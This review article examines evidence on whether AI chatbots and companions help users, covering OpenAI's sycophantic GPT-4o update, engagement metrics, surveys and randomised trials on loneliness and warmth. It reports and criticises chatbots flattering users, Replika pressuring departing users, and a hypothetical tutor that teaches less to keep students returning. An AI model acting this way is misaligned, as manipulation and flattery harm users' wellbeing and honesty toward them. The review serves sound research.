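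OpenAI's A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because such tests look partly at thumbs-up ratings, which training had already taught the model to earn. A reply that pleased people without helping them could therefore do well in both training and testing. Training probably did more of the damage, because a reward signal scores replies throughout training and so has many more chances to influence a model. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, notes that an A/B test supplies only one bit of information for each proposed update, and argues that such tests probably haven't shaped models' behaviour much so far.

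The test correctly showed that people liked HH and returned to it more, but OpenAI withdrew HH after complaints from users and a review by its own staff. OpenAI did not report any measurement of how users fared in either of its accounts, and there might have been little to measure after a few days. The version that replaced HH was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged, but it had improvements in maths, science and coding that OpenAI wanted to keep.

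Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. These cases suggest that sycophancy can be more than an annoyance, but they don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not have happened otherwise, or how often it helped someone through one. The trials that randomly assign people a sycophantic model matter for this reason.

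### What companies say they measure

In August 2025, OpenAI set out its aims for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on this measure.

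By October OpenAI was worried about growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Some people did miss the old model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI was about to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them protested.

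An interviewer on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (March 2026) asked Turley to divide 100 points among the metrics on the company's dashboard. Turley put all 100 on long-term retention, reasoning that people who come back after three months are having real problems solved. Turley had also said that no single metric captures whether ChatGPT helps people achieve their goals.

Three-month retention is a better proxy than minutes per day or next-day returns. The appeal of flattery may have faded by then, and a person who stops using a product and returns months later, as many ChatGPT users reportedly do, has probably thought about it. But people can also keep returning because their classmates use the product or because they can no longer manage without it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* raises the possibility of an AI tutor that teaches less in each session so that the student needs more sessions.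 That tutor would score very well on three-month retention, Turley's preferred measure.

In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, tells business customers to look past active users and count completed work. A support team, for example, would define a resolved customer issue, then track how many of the AI's results were ready to use, how many needed correcting and how many a person had to finish. This method leaves out what the team would have achieved without AI, but it is much closer to measuring benefit than counting users is. But when OpenAI reports on its own growth in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, it cites record numbers of weekly and daily users.

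Replika's leaders have said for years that engagement is not their target. In Axios' *Replika exec* (2023), one executive said the company needed to be "vigilant about not optimizing for engagement". In 2025 its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said its goal was human flourishing, which TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025) lists as close relationships, life satisfaction, purpose and mental health. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but stating a goal doesn't show that the app achieves it, and Replika pressured departing users in 31% of De Freitas and colleagues' test chats. Replika also charges for intimate relationships with its characters. An interviewer for MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) suggested that this might tie users more closely to the app. Kuyda agreed that it did, "like with any big product",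 and saw nothing wrong with that if it helped people feel better.

Character.AI's chief executive has publicised usage figures, including an average of 80 minutes a day. The Decoder describes the audience as mostly Gen Z or younger.

OpenAI has published some research on outcomes. With the MIT Media Lab, it studied how emotional use of ChatGPT relates to wellbeing, partly through a month-long trial. It has also estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI can use these percentages to help decide where to put safeguards, but without a comparison group it can't tell from them whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

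OpenAI sometimes describes its safety work in terms of engagement too. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it reports "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. This suggests that families are using the controls, but it doesn't show whether the controls protect teenagers.

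## Surveys, follow-ups and sudden shutdowns

Researchers outside these companies can't choose who gets which chatbot, but they can ask users how they are doing. Much of the research on AI companions relies on such surveys. They reach people who have used a product for months or years, which short trials can't, but those people decided for themselves whether to use it and how much.

### Intensive use and companionship on Character.AI

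In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Participants answered six questions about wellbeing, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. Of these participants, 237 also donated chats containing a total of 464,687 messages.

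The researchers measured engagement with a seven-item "intensity" score. Two items covered how many chatbots people used and how long they spent with them each day. The other five covered their emotional connection to the chatbots and how chatting fit into their routine. Reported wellbeing was 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. (The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but its models predict scores around 4.6, which implies that the coefficients are points on the questionnaire's scale.) A company that saw only this result might think its most engaged customers were thriving, and miss that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than people who came for entertainment, curiosity or productivity at the same level of intensity. That difference is about the same as the gap between single users and those with a partner.

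The companionship gap was small among light users and about 0.7 points among heavy ones. Wellbeing was 0.30 points higher for each SD of intensity among people with other motives, but the difference was roughly zero (0.30 − 0.31) among companionship users, so heavy companionship users were no worse off than light ones.

Companionship users who were more willing to tell a chatbot personal things, by contrast, reported lower wellbeing, by about 0.3 points per standard deviation of self-disclosure. One possible reason is that people in trouble have more distress to disclose. In the donated chats, conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress, and 18% touched on suicidal thoughts.

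Both patterns rest on a single question about people's main reason for using chatbots. Only 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, chose companionship. When GPT-4o classified participants' own descriptions of their chatbot relationships, 51% counted as companionship users. This larger group still had lower wellbeing, by 0.32 points, but neither intensity nor disclosure detectably changed the gap. Among participants who donated chats, those with a larger share of companionship sessions also tended to have lower wellbeing, while the link between intensity and higher wellbeing disappeared.

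In the survey, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same extent however many close friends and relatives people had. Those with fewer were somewhat more likely to use chatbots this way, and they disclosed more. These findings give little support to the hope that AI companions help people who have nobody else to talk to.

Overall intensity did interact with network size. Zhang and colleagues found that a large network was associated with a smaller wellbeing advantage among intensive users, and suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The same coefficient also supports the more favourable interpretation that heavy use appears best for isolated people, since one SD of intensity was associated with about 0.36 points more wellbeing among people with small networks (1 SD below average) and 0.14 among people with large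 ones. The survey can't show which interpretation is right.

Stanford's own news story, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, reported that users with limited networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". But participants filled in only one survey, so nobody knows how lonely they had been before. Unhappy people may be more likely to look for company in an app. The paper lists this possibility, known as reverse causation. In a smaller survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not.

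### The same users a year later

A follow-up can at least show what changed. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 1,182 Character.AI users about a year after their first survey. Of the 439 who answered again, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, but the researchers found an indirect path. Intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who were using chatbots intensively at the follow-up reported lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would have predicted. Multiplying the two steps gives a very small fall in wellbeing, about 0.03 SD for each SD of initial intensity. In the original survey, by contrast, intensive users were happier.

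The team then tested whether displacement of in-person time could explain the association. At the follow-up, each SD of intensity was associated with 0.17 SD less time spent with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. This path comes to about −0.02 SD. The abstract describes the link between engagement and wellbeing as "mainly explained" by reduced contact with people, but the unexplained part is −0.06 SD, more than twice as large. That part wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but this doesn't show that it is zero.

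The researchers also measured time with other people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after chatbot use rose. Someone whose flatmates had moved out might see fewer people, feel worse and use a chatbot more. A sample containing many such people would produce the same figures even if chatbot use hadn't reduced anyone's time with other people.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not come back, mostly because 59.5% of the original sample had left Prolific, the recruitment website. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional SD of initial intensity and 27% lower for each additional SD of initial wellbeing. Losing people who were both heavy users and happy would push the remaining sample towards a negative association, which may partly explain why the sign changed.

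Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The number of tasks people had completed on Prolific could be such a variable, and it strongly predicted returning. But the correction can't recover the answers of people who left for reasons the model doesn't include.

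### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

More frequent surveys show the order of events more clearly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that they sent out four surveys at four-month intervals, and that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

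People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation four months later. The two may reinforce each other, but the evidence that chatbot use increases isolation depends on a single survey question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to companion use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

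A third factor could cause both chatbot use and isolation, even when we know which came first. The researchers accounted for events such as breakups and house moves, but a slowly worsening illness could lead someone to turn to a chatbot in March and leave them more isolated by July.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to account for self-selection with a comparison group. They collected Reddit posts by people who wrote about "my Replika", from the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these people with Reddit users who posted about ordinary chatbots, about voice assistants, or about neither. The matching used propensity scores, which estimate from someone's earlier posts how likely they were to be in the Replika group. They then subtracted the change in each comparison group from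 the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences.

Language suggesting loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts rose more among the Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. So did language about relationships with other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a good sign. By the difference-in-differences estimate, the share of posts that a classifier labelled lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more than in the comparison groups, or about one extra post in 200. For suicidal language, the extra rise was 0.6 to 1.4 points. Some of the paper's figures look alarming because they are relative, such as loneliness language being 63% to 106% higher than in the comparison groups.

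Matching on earlier posts can't account for something that happens just as a person installs the app. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, one of whom had lost a partner and chosen a character who resembled her. A person in that position would probably write more about grief and loneliness even without a chatbot.

The start dates are doubtful too, because people can use Replika for months before they post about it. The team sampled the forum from January 2023, and in February Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Anyone who first posted to protest the removal would appear in the data as a new user whose mood then got worse.

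### A mental health chatbot with the opposite pattern

Heavy users look much better off in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot, Ash, is designed specifically for mental health support. The researchers grouped its users by eight features of their behaviour. Of these users, 52.2% dropped out early, 25.3% came back weekly, 16.8% showed a pattern the paper calls "concentrated", 4.1% were intensive users and 1.6% were power users.

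Clinical results exist for only 298 of the 102,684 people, who filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety at the start and again three weeks later. Their depression fell by 0.51 SD and their anxiety by 0.57 SD. The study also found a dose-response association, in which outcomes get better (or worse) with more use. To check it in a larger group, the researchers used a model to estimate depression scores for 23,813 users. Estimated depression fell by 0.54 SD among power users and 0.13 SD among early dropouts.

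These are large improvements, but there was no comparison group without Ash, so some of the change may be ordinary recovery. An app with no effect could also produce the gradient between heavy and light users, although that gradient looks like stronger evidence. Suppose 1,000 people with the same depression score start using an app with no effect, and half would improve by 6 points on their own. People who are recovering have more energy and may credit the app, so 60% of them keep using it, compared with 20% of the rest.

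| | Keep using the app | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would improve by 6 points anyway | 300 | 200 |
| Would not improve | 100 | 400 |
| Average improvement | 4.5 points | 2 points |

Users improve by 3 points on average, and the regular users improve more than twice as much as the dropouts, though the app contributed to neither result. If dropouts are also less likely to fill in the second questionnaire, the average improvement will look even larger.

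Self-selection can also make an app look harmful. Suppose half of another 1,000 people are lonely and score 4 on a wellbeing scale, while the rest score 6. If 40% of the lonely people use a companion app, compared with 10% of the others, its users average 4.4 and everyone else 5.2. Even if the app raised each user's wellbeing by half a point, its users would still average only 4.9.

The contrast between Character.AI and Ash might therefore reflect a difference between the products, or in who uses them and who stays. Wolfe and colleagues treat their results as evidence of clinical value. They also warn against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, because different outcomes were related to different aspects of use.

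### When a companion changes or disappears

Shutdowns avoid part of this problem because the company, not the user, decides when use ends. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed, changed or restricted a companion that people were already using. The cases include several of the best known:

- Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 left the companions themselves in place. Earlier research by De Freitas and co-authors, which Do and colleagues review, found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that they mourned it.
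- Soulmate, a companion app, closed completely after about a week's notice. Many of the 58 users who described the closure to a researcher called it a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service.
- Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money when a funding round collapsed. Parents had to deal with their children's distress as well as the technical problem of keeping the robot working, although Embodied released software meant to preserve its basic functions.
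- OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, months before the model's retirement in February 2026. Users who protested described it as a friend or companion, though some also depended on it for practical tasks.

For 19 of the cases, the researchers could measure the reaction on Reddit. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from companion forums, starting 90 days before each change and ending 14 days after it. They used the earlier posts, along with forums about films, mental health and Alexa, to estimate how the companion forums would have looked without the change. In a typical case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%, though that estimate is less certain. Stress then eased at a rate that would return it to its previous level in about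 15 days.

The reaction was stronger when a change removed something people relied on for the relationship. For loneliness and depression, it was also stronger when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations. Even a minor technical update may affect users strongly.

These figures describe forums rather than individual users. People who are upset have more reason to post, so a forum's average mood can fall even if most users hardly notice the change. The list also includes only cases where users lost access entirely or there was a documented backlash, so it leaves out smaller changes that nobody minded.

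### What distress at a loss can show

A smaller study, *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023), followed 13 people in Osaka, aged 83 on average, who lived alone and had a small talking robot called RoBoHoN for one to four months. When the researchers took the robot away, the participants rated their agreement with "I feel lonely" at 1.77 out of 5 on average. Two months later the average had risen to 2.77, although ten of the 13 told interviewers that the loneliness had lasted a week or less. None regretted having had the robot.

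The study has no loneliness rating from before the robot arrived, so it doesn't establish that the robot had been keeping loneliness down by a full point. If the participants started at about 2.77, the robot helped while they had it, and they then returned to their earlier level. If they started at about 1.77, the robot didn't reduce their loneliness, and losing it left them worse off than before it arrived. Ageing, illness or the season could also account for some of the change, since there was no comparison group that kept the robot or never had one.

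Distress at a shutdown is good evidence of attachment, but the loss can be larger or smaller than the benefit the product gave, because people change while they use it. One woman in Osaka said that talking to RoBoHoN had made her more open with other people, and that she stayed more open after the robot was gone. Another woman's carer reported more screaming and yelling at night after the removal, and didn't want the robot back.

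The remaining participants may also have been less attached to their robots than the original group, because the study excluded three others who bought a robot of the same type when the researchers came to collect theirs. Randomly choosing who keeps a product would provide the missing comparison group, but it would still measure how losing the product affects people who already have it.

Work tools raise the same difficulty. In November 2025 a failure at the internet company Cloudflare took ChatGPT offline for many people at once. Such outages are useful to researchers because they are unrelated to how any particular user is feeling, but they are usually too short to show much beyond inconvenience. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a longer interruption by asking heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to go without them for four working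 days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. The ten people whose diaries they analysed were six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and an English tutor.

Participants were frustrated and often underestimated how long a task would take. Some put work off until the study ended, and the tutor worked overtime. Participants felt they were imposing when they asked a person for help, although two found that help better than a chatbot's. Several also understood their work more clearly and felt it was more their own. These reactions would lead to opposite verdicts on the same tool, depending on whether it was judged by speed or understanding.

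All ten said that relying on AI had held back their skills, and the developer admitted being unable to "even catch a bug". Four days without AI can reveal such a gap, but not its cause. One undergraduate had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't expect to be able to. Without ChatGPT, that student might have learned to code or dropped the course.

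## Trials that assign people a chatbot

A survey of chatbot users can't separate the product's effects from people's reasons for choosing it. A randomised trial can, but its findings depend on what the comparison group gets. Some researchers have compared a chatbot with journaling, a waiting list or a human partner, which tests whether people are better off having the chatbot. Others have compared two chatbots, such as a warm one and a cold one. Those trials measure the effects of a design choice on people, but not whether either chatbot is better than none.

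### Loneliness after fifteen minutes

The most favourable results for AI companions are for loneliness measured straight after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot companion, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale with either the chatbot or the human partner. It fell by 3 points with YouTube, a drop that could be due to chance, and rose by 5 among people who did nothing.

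These four groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each, because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question. The results held when they included those people. The human partners were also strangers from the same crowdworking website, whom the software paired within a minute, so matching them is a fairly low standard.

A later experiment with 1,381 people is more informative because everyone spent the 15 minutes typing to a chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions.

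| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| General assistant that avoids emotional replies | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 0.50 SD more than the limited bot and by 0.38 SD more than the assistant. Because people were randomly assigned a chatbot, this is good evidence that a caring manner makes people feel less lonely, at least for a few minutes. De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to feeling heard. That explanation is less certain, because they didn't randomly assign people to feel heard, and people whose mood had improved for another reason might also have rated the companion as a better listener.

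In the first experiment, people expected the chatbot to leave them lonelier than it did. On a measure that combined loneliness and disconnection, they predicted a score of 44 and then reported 34. The error was smaller in a week-long trial a year later, when people predicted that each chat would reduce loneliness by 4.4 points and the average reduction was 5.9. If many people make this mistake, some who would benefit from a companion will never try one, and usage will understate how much the product could help them.

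### Whether the relief lasts

In that week-long trial, one group talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. Once a day, a control group just answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness was about 5 points lower after a chat than in the control group, though the gap was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Companion users' loneliness scores before their chats averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group scored 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. Loneliness fell over the week among companion users, but it fell at least as fast in the control group, so the decline can't be attributed to the companion. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily survey itself as a form of care.

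More people dropped out of the companion group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the results were similar when the dropouts were included. Users who sent more messages also had slightly larger drops in loneliness, by 0.08 points per message. This is some evidence for engagement as a proxy for benefit, although people who were enjoying a chat may simply have written more. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) describes the effect as "acute rather than durable relief". Feeling less lonely for fifteen minutes is still a benefit, but a smaller one than the title *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* might suggest.

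A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested for lasting change more directly. Psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student every day, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% in each of the others.

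Students were in a less negative mood immediately after talking to Sam than after journaling, but the trial found no detectable change in loneliness after two weeks. Li told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely if researchers ask them right after an interaction.

Engagement in this trial only partly tracked benefit. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting Sam or a person, so message counts would not have shown the difference in outcomes. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students' behavior after the trial was more informative. A third of those with a human partner swapped contact details, while very few kept talking to Sam. But UBC also reports that students were more likely to continue with Sam than with the journal, which had done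 just as much for their loneliness, possibly because Sam improved their mood.

Li thinks that students felt less lonely when they could give support as well as receive it, and they did express much less empathy to Sam than to people. Other possible explanations are that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that a classmate can invite someone to a study group. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The groups had about 100 students each, so the comparison between Sam and journaling has a margin of error of roughly 0.28 SD either way, and a small benefit could easily have gone undetected. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with.

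A smaller trial had similar results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their social lives more, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to see it that way.

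### Six weeks with a wellbeing app

The best evidence of a benefit that lasts beyond the conversation comes from a trial of Flourish, the wellness app that used no manipulative farewells in the earlier audit. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks briefly with users about how they feel and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week or join a waiting list. Students answered surveys every two weeks for six weeks.

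Cachia and Zhao are employees and board members of Flourish Science, which makes the app. A third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also co-wrote the audit of farewells and the loneliness experiments. The remaining authors, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflicts of interest. The team registered the trial in advance and analysed all students by their assigned group, including those who barely used the app. Both practices limit how much researchers' hopes can influence the result.

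By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also gained more in belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of meaning, relationships and self-acceptance) declined in the waiting-list group and held steady in the app group. Cachia and colleagues found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic abilities.

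The gains are statistically fragile. The app group's trend was significantly better on six outcomes, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. With about a dozen outcomes, none of the six would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. But such corrections are strict when outcomes are closely related, and the favourable results point in the same direction.

The waiting list is a bigger problem because students on it knew they were getting nothing, while students with Flourish knew they were supposed to be improving, and every outcome was self-reported. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect could come from feeling supported or from wanting to give the expected answer. They cite students' favourable comments as further evidence, but these could reflect the same expectations. A third group with a simple journal, like the one in Li's trial, would have helped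 test for this.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial is the best test so far of whether a chatbot's warmth is good for people. Its 2,028 participants were representative of UK adults. They talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and 89% completed the study. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, which it did by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and expressing care.

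Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they trained the vector to shift those numbers towards relationship-seeking behaviour. They then added a chosen amount of it while the model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote its replies. A multiplier of +1 gave the warmest version, 0 left the model unchanged, and −1 gave a cold and formal version. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and gave some chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

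Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. This is partly habituation, in which people respond less to something as they get used to it. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so about half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. Participants rated both kinds equally helpful throughout.

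A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people value warmth, although the warm versions were still ahead after a month. The most engaging setting was moderate, with a multiplier of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 already had a multiplier of 0.28.

Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, a measure called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. It also rose by about 2 points a week overall, and a little faster for warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose their chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing bond. The approaching end can't explain the difference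 between warm and cold chatbots, though, because both groups were about to lose theirs.

People who had talked to a warm chatbot were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points. At the end, 44% of participants took an optional chance to say goodbye, but this rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold chatbots. Because the trial fixed how often people chatted, it couldn't show whether warmth would have made them choose to come back more often.

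To measure wanting and liking separately for each person, Kirk and colleagues looked at whether separation distress and enjoyment rose or fell over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The share of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, 23%, means little by itself. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% of people would show both. The observed share is lower, which means wanting and liking tended to move together. Some people would also show this combination through ordinary variation in their answers.

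The randomised comparison is better evidence that the separation is real. Assigning people a warm chatbot rather than a cold one put about one more person in every 23 into that cell. Among people who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot, the condition closest to using a companion app, the figure was one in 11. Separation distress is an imperfect measure of wanting, because a person can be sad to lose something without feeling driven to use it.

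After a month, chatbot warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 SD (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects. Warm chatbots made people feel slightly better just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

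Kirk and colleagues also conclude that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, but the random assignment doesn't support that claim because everyone in the trial used a chatbot for a month. The comparison with less use comes from a separate study of 1,506 people who had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between the two studies. In this comparison, people who discussed personal matters for a month did about as well as those who had a single conversation, while those who discussed politics did 0.09 SD better. The researchers suggest that personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

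Memory made little difference to enjoyment or health. A five-day trial by Google DeepMind also suggests that personalisation matters less than spending time with the model. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked for relationship advice from a model with no information about them, one with a memory of earlier sessions, or one with a profile based on a survey. Whichever version people had, how close they felt to the model and how useful they found it changed over the week mainly with repeated use, so a company that tests a feature in one session will miss such changes.

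### A chatbot that takes the user's side

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, too soon to learn how it would have affected people's relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy over a longer period with three chatbots based on an earlier version of GPT-4o. One supported whatever the user thought, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user. Models tend to be agreeable by default, so the researchers ran each of the impartial chatbot's replies through the model again to remove any leftover validation.

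In one experiment, people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them. The 500 participants had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

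The three-week trial assigned a different group of 1,364 American adults to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to do harm in those cases. The results may therefore overstate the effect of everyday use.

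People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 (d = 0.20). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice. They spent just as much time with other people as the neutral chatbot group did.

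Ibrahim and colleagues think friends seem less understanding by comparison with a chatbot that always seems to understand. Consistent with this idea, people in an earlier experiment expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot (d = 0.18). In the three-week trial, however, people did not feel significantly less understood by others, and the researchers found no difference between the chatbots in emotional wellbeing.

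The drop in social satisfaction is only relative to the neutral chatbot. The reported comparison leaves out the group without a chatbot, which answered surveys only at the start and end. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, the neutral one may have raised it, or both may have happened. The researchers had also registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome, so another trial should check the result before anyone relies on it heavily.

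People in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it kept no memory of past conversations, whereas people in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood over time. Ibrahim and colleagues used a different model and let people choose among 16 topics. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and habituation may depend a good deal on the product.

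### Advice that people follow

Acting on a chatbot's advice might seem a better sign of benefit than enjoying the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported what they had done and how they were doing.

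Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. More than 60% reported following advice even when the researchers' software rated it as high-stakes. These figures are based on people's own accounts, so some may have overstated how far they followed the advice.

Following the advice didn't lead to a lasting advantage. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing, by 0.09. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). About 6–8% of people in each group developed worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a subgroup without it showing in the average. However, the researchers had added a filter that blocked potentially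 harmful replies, and without it 22 participants would have seen at least one.

A company could easily have used these data to claim that its advice works. People who followed the advice on their problems improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up than people who didn't. But in the hobby group, the corresponding difference was larger, at 0.17. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions were about.

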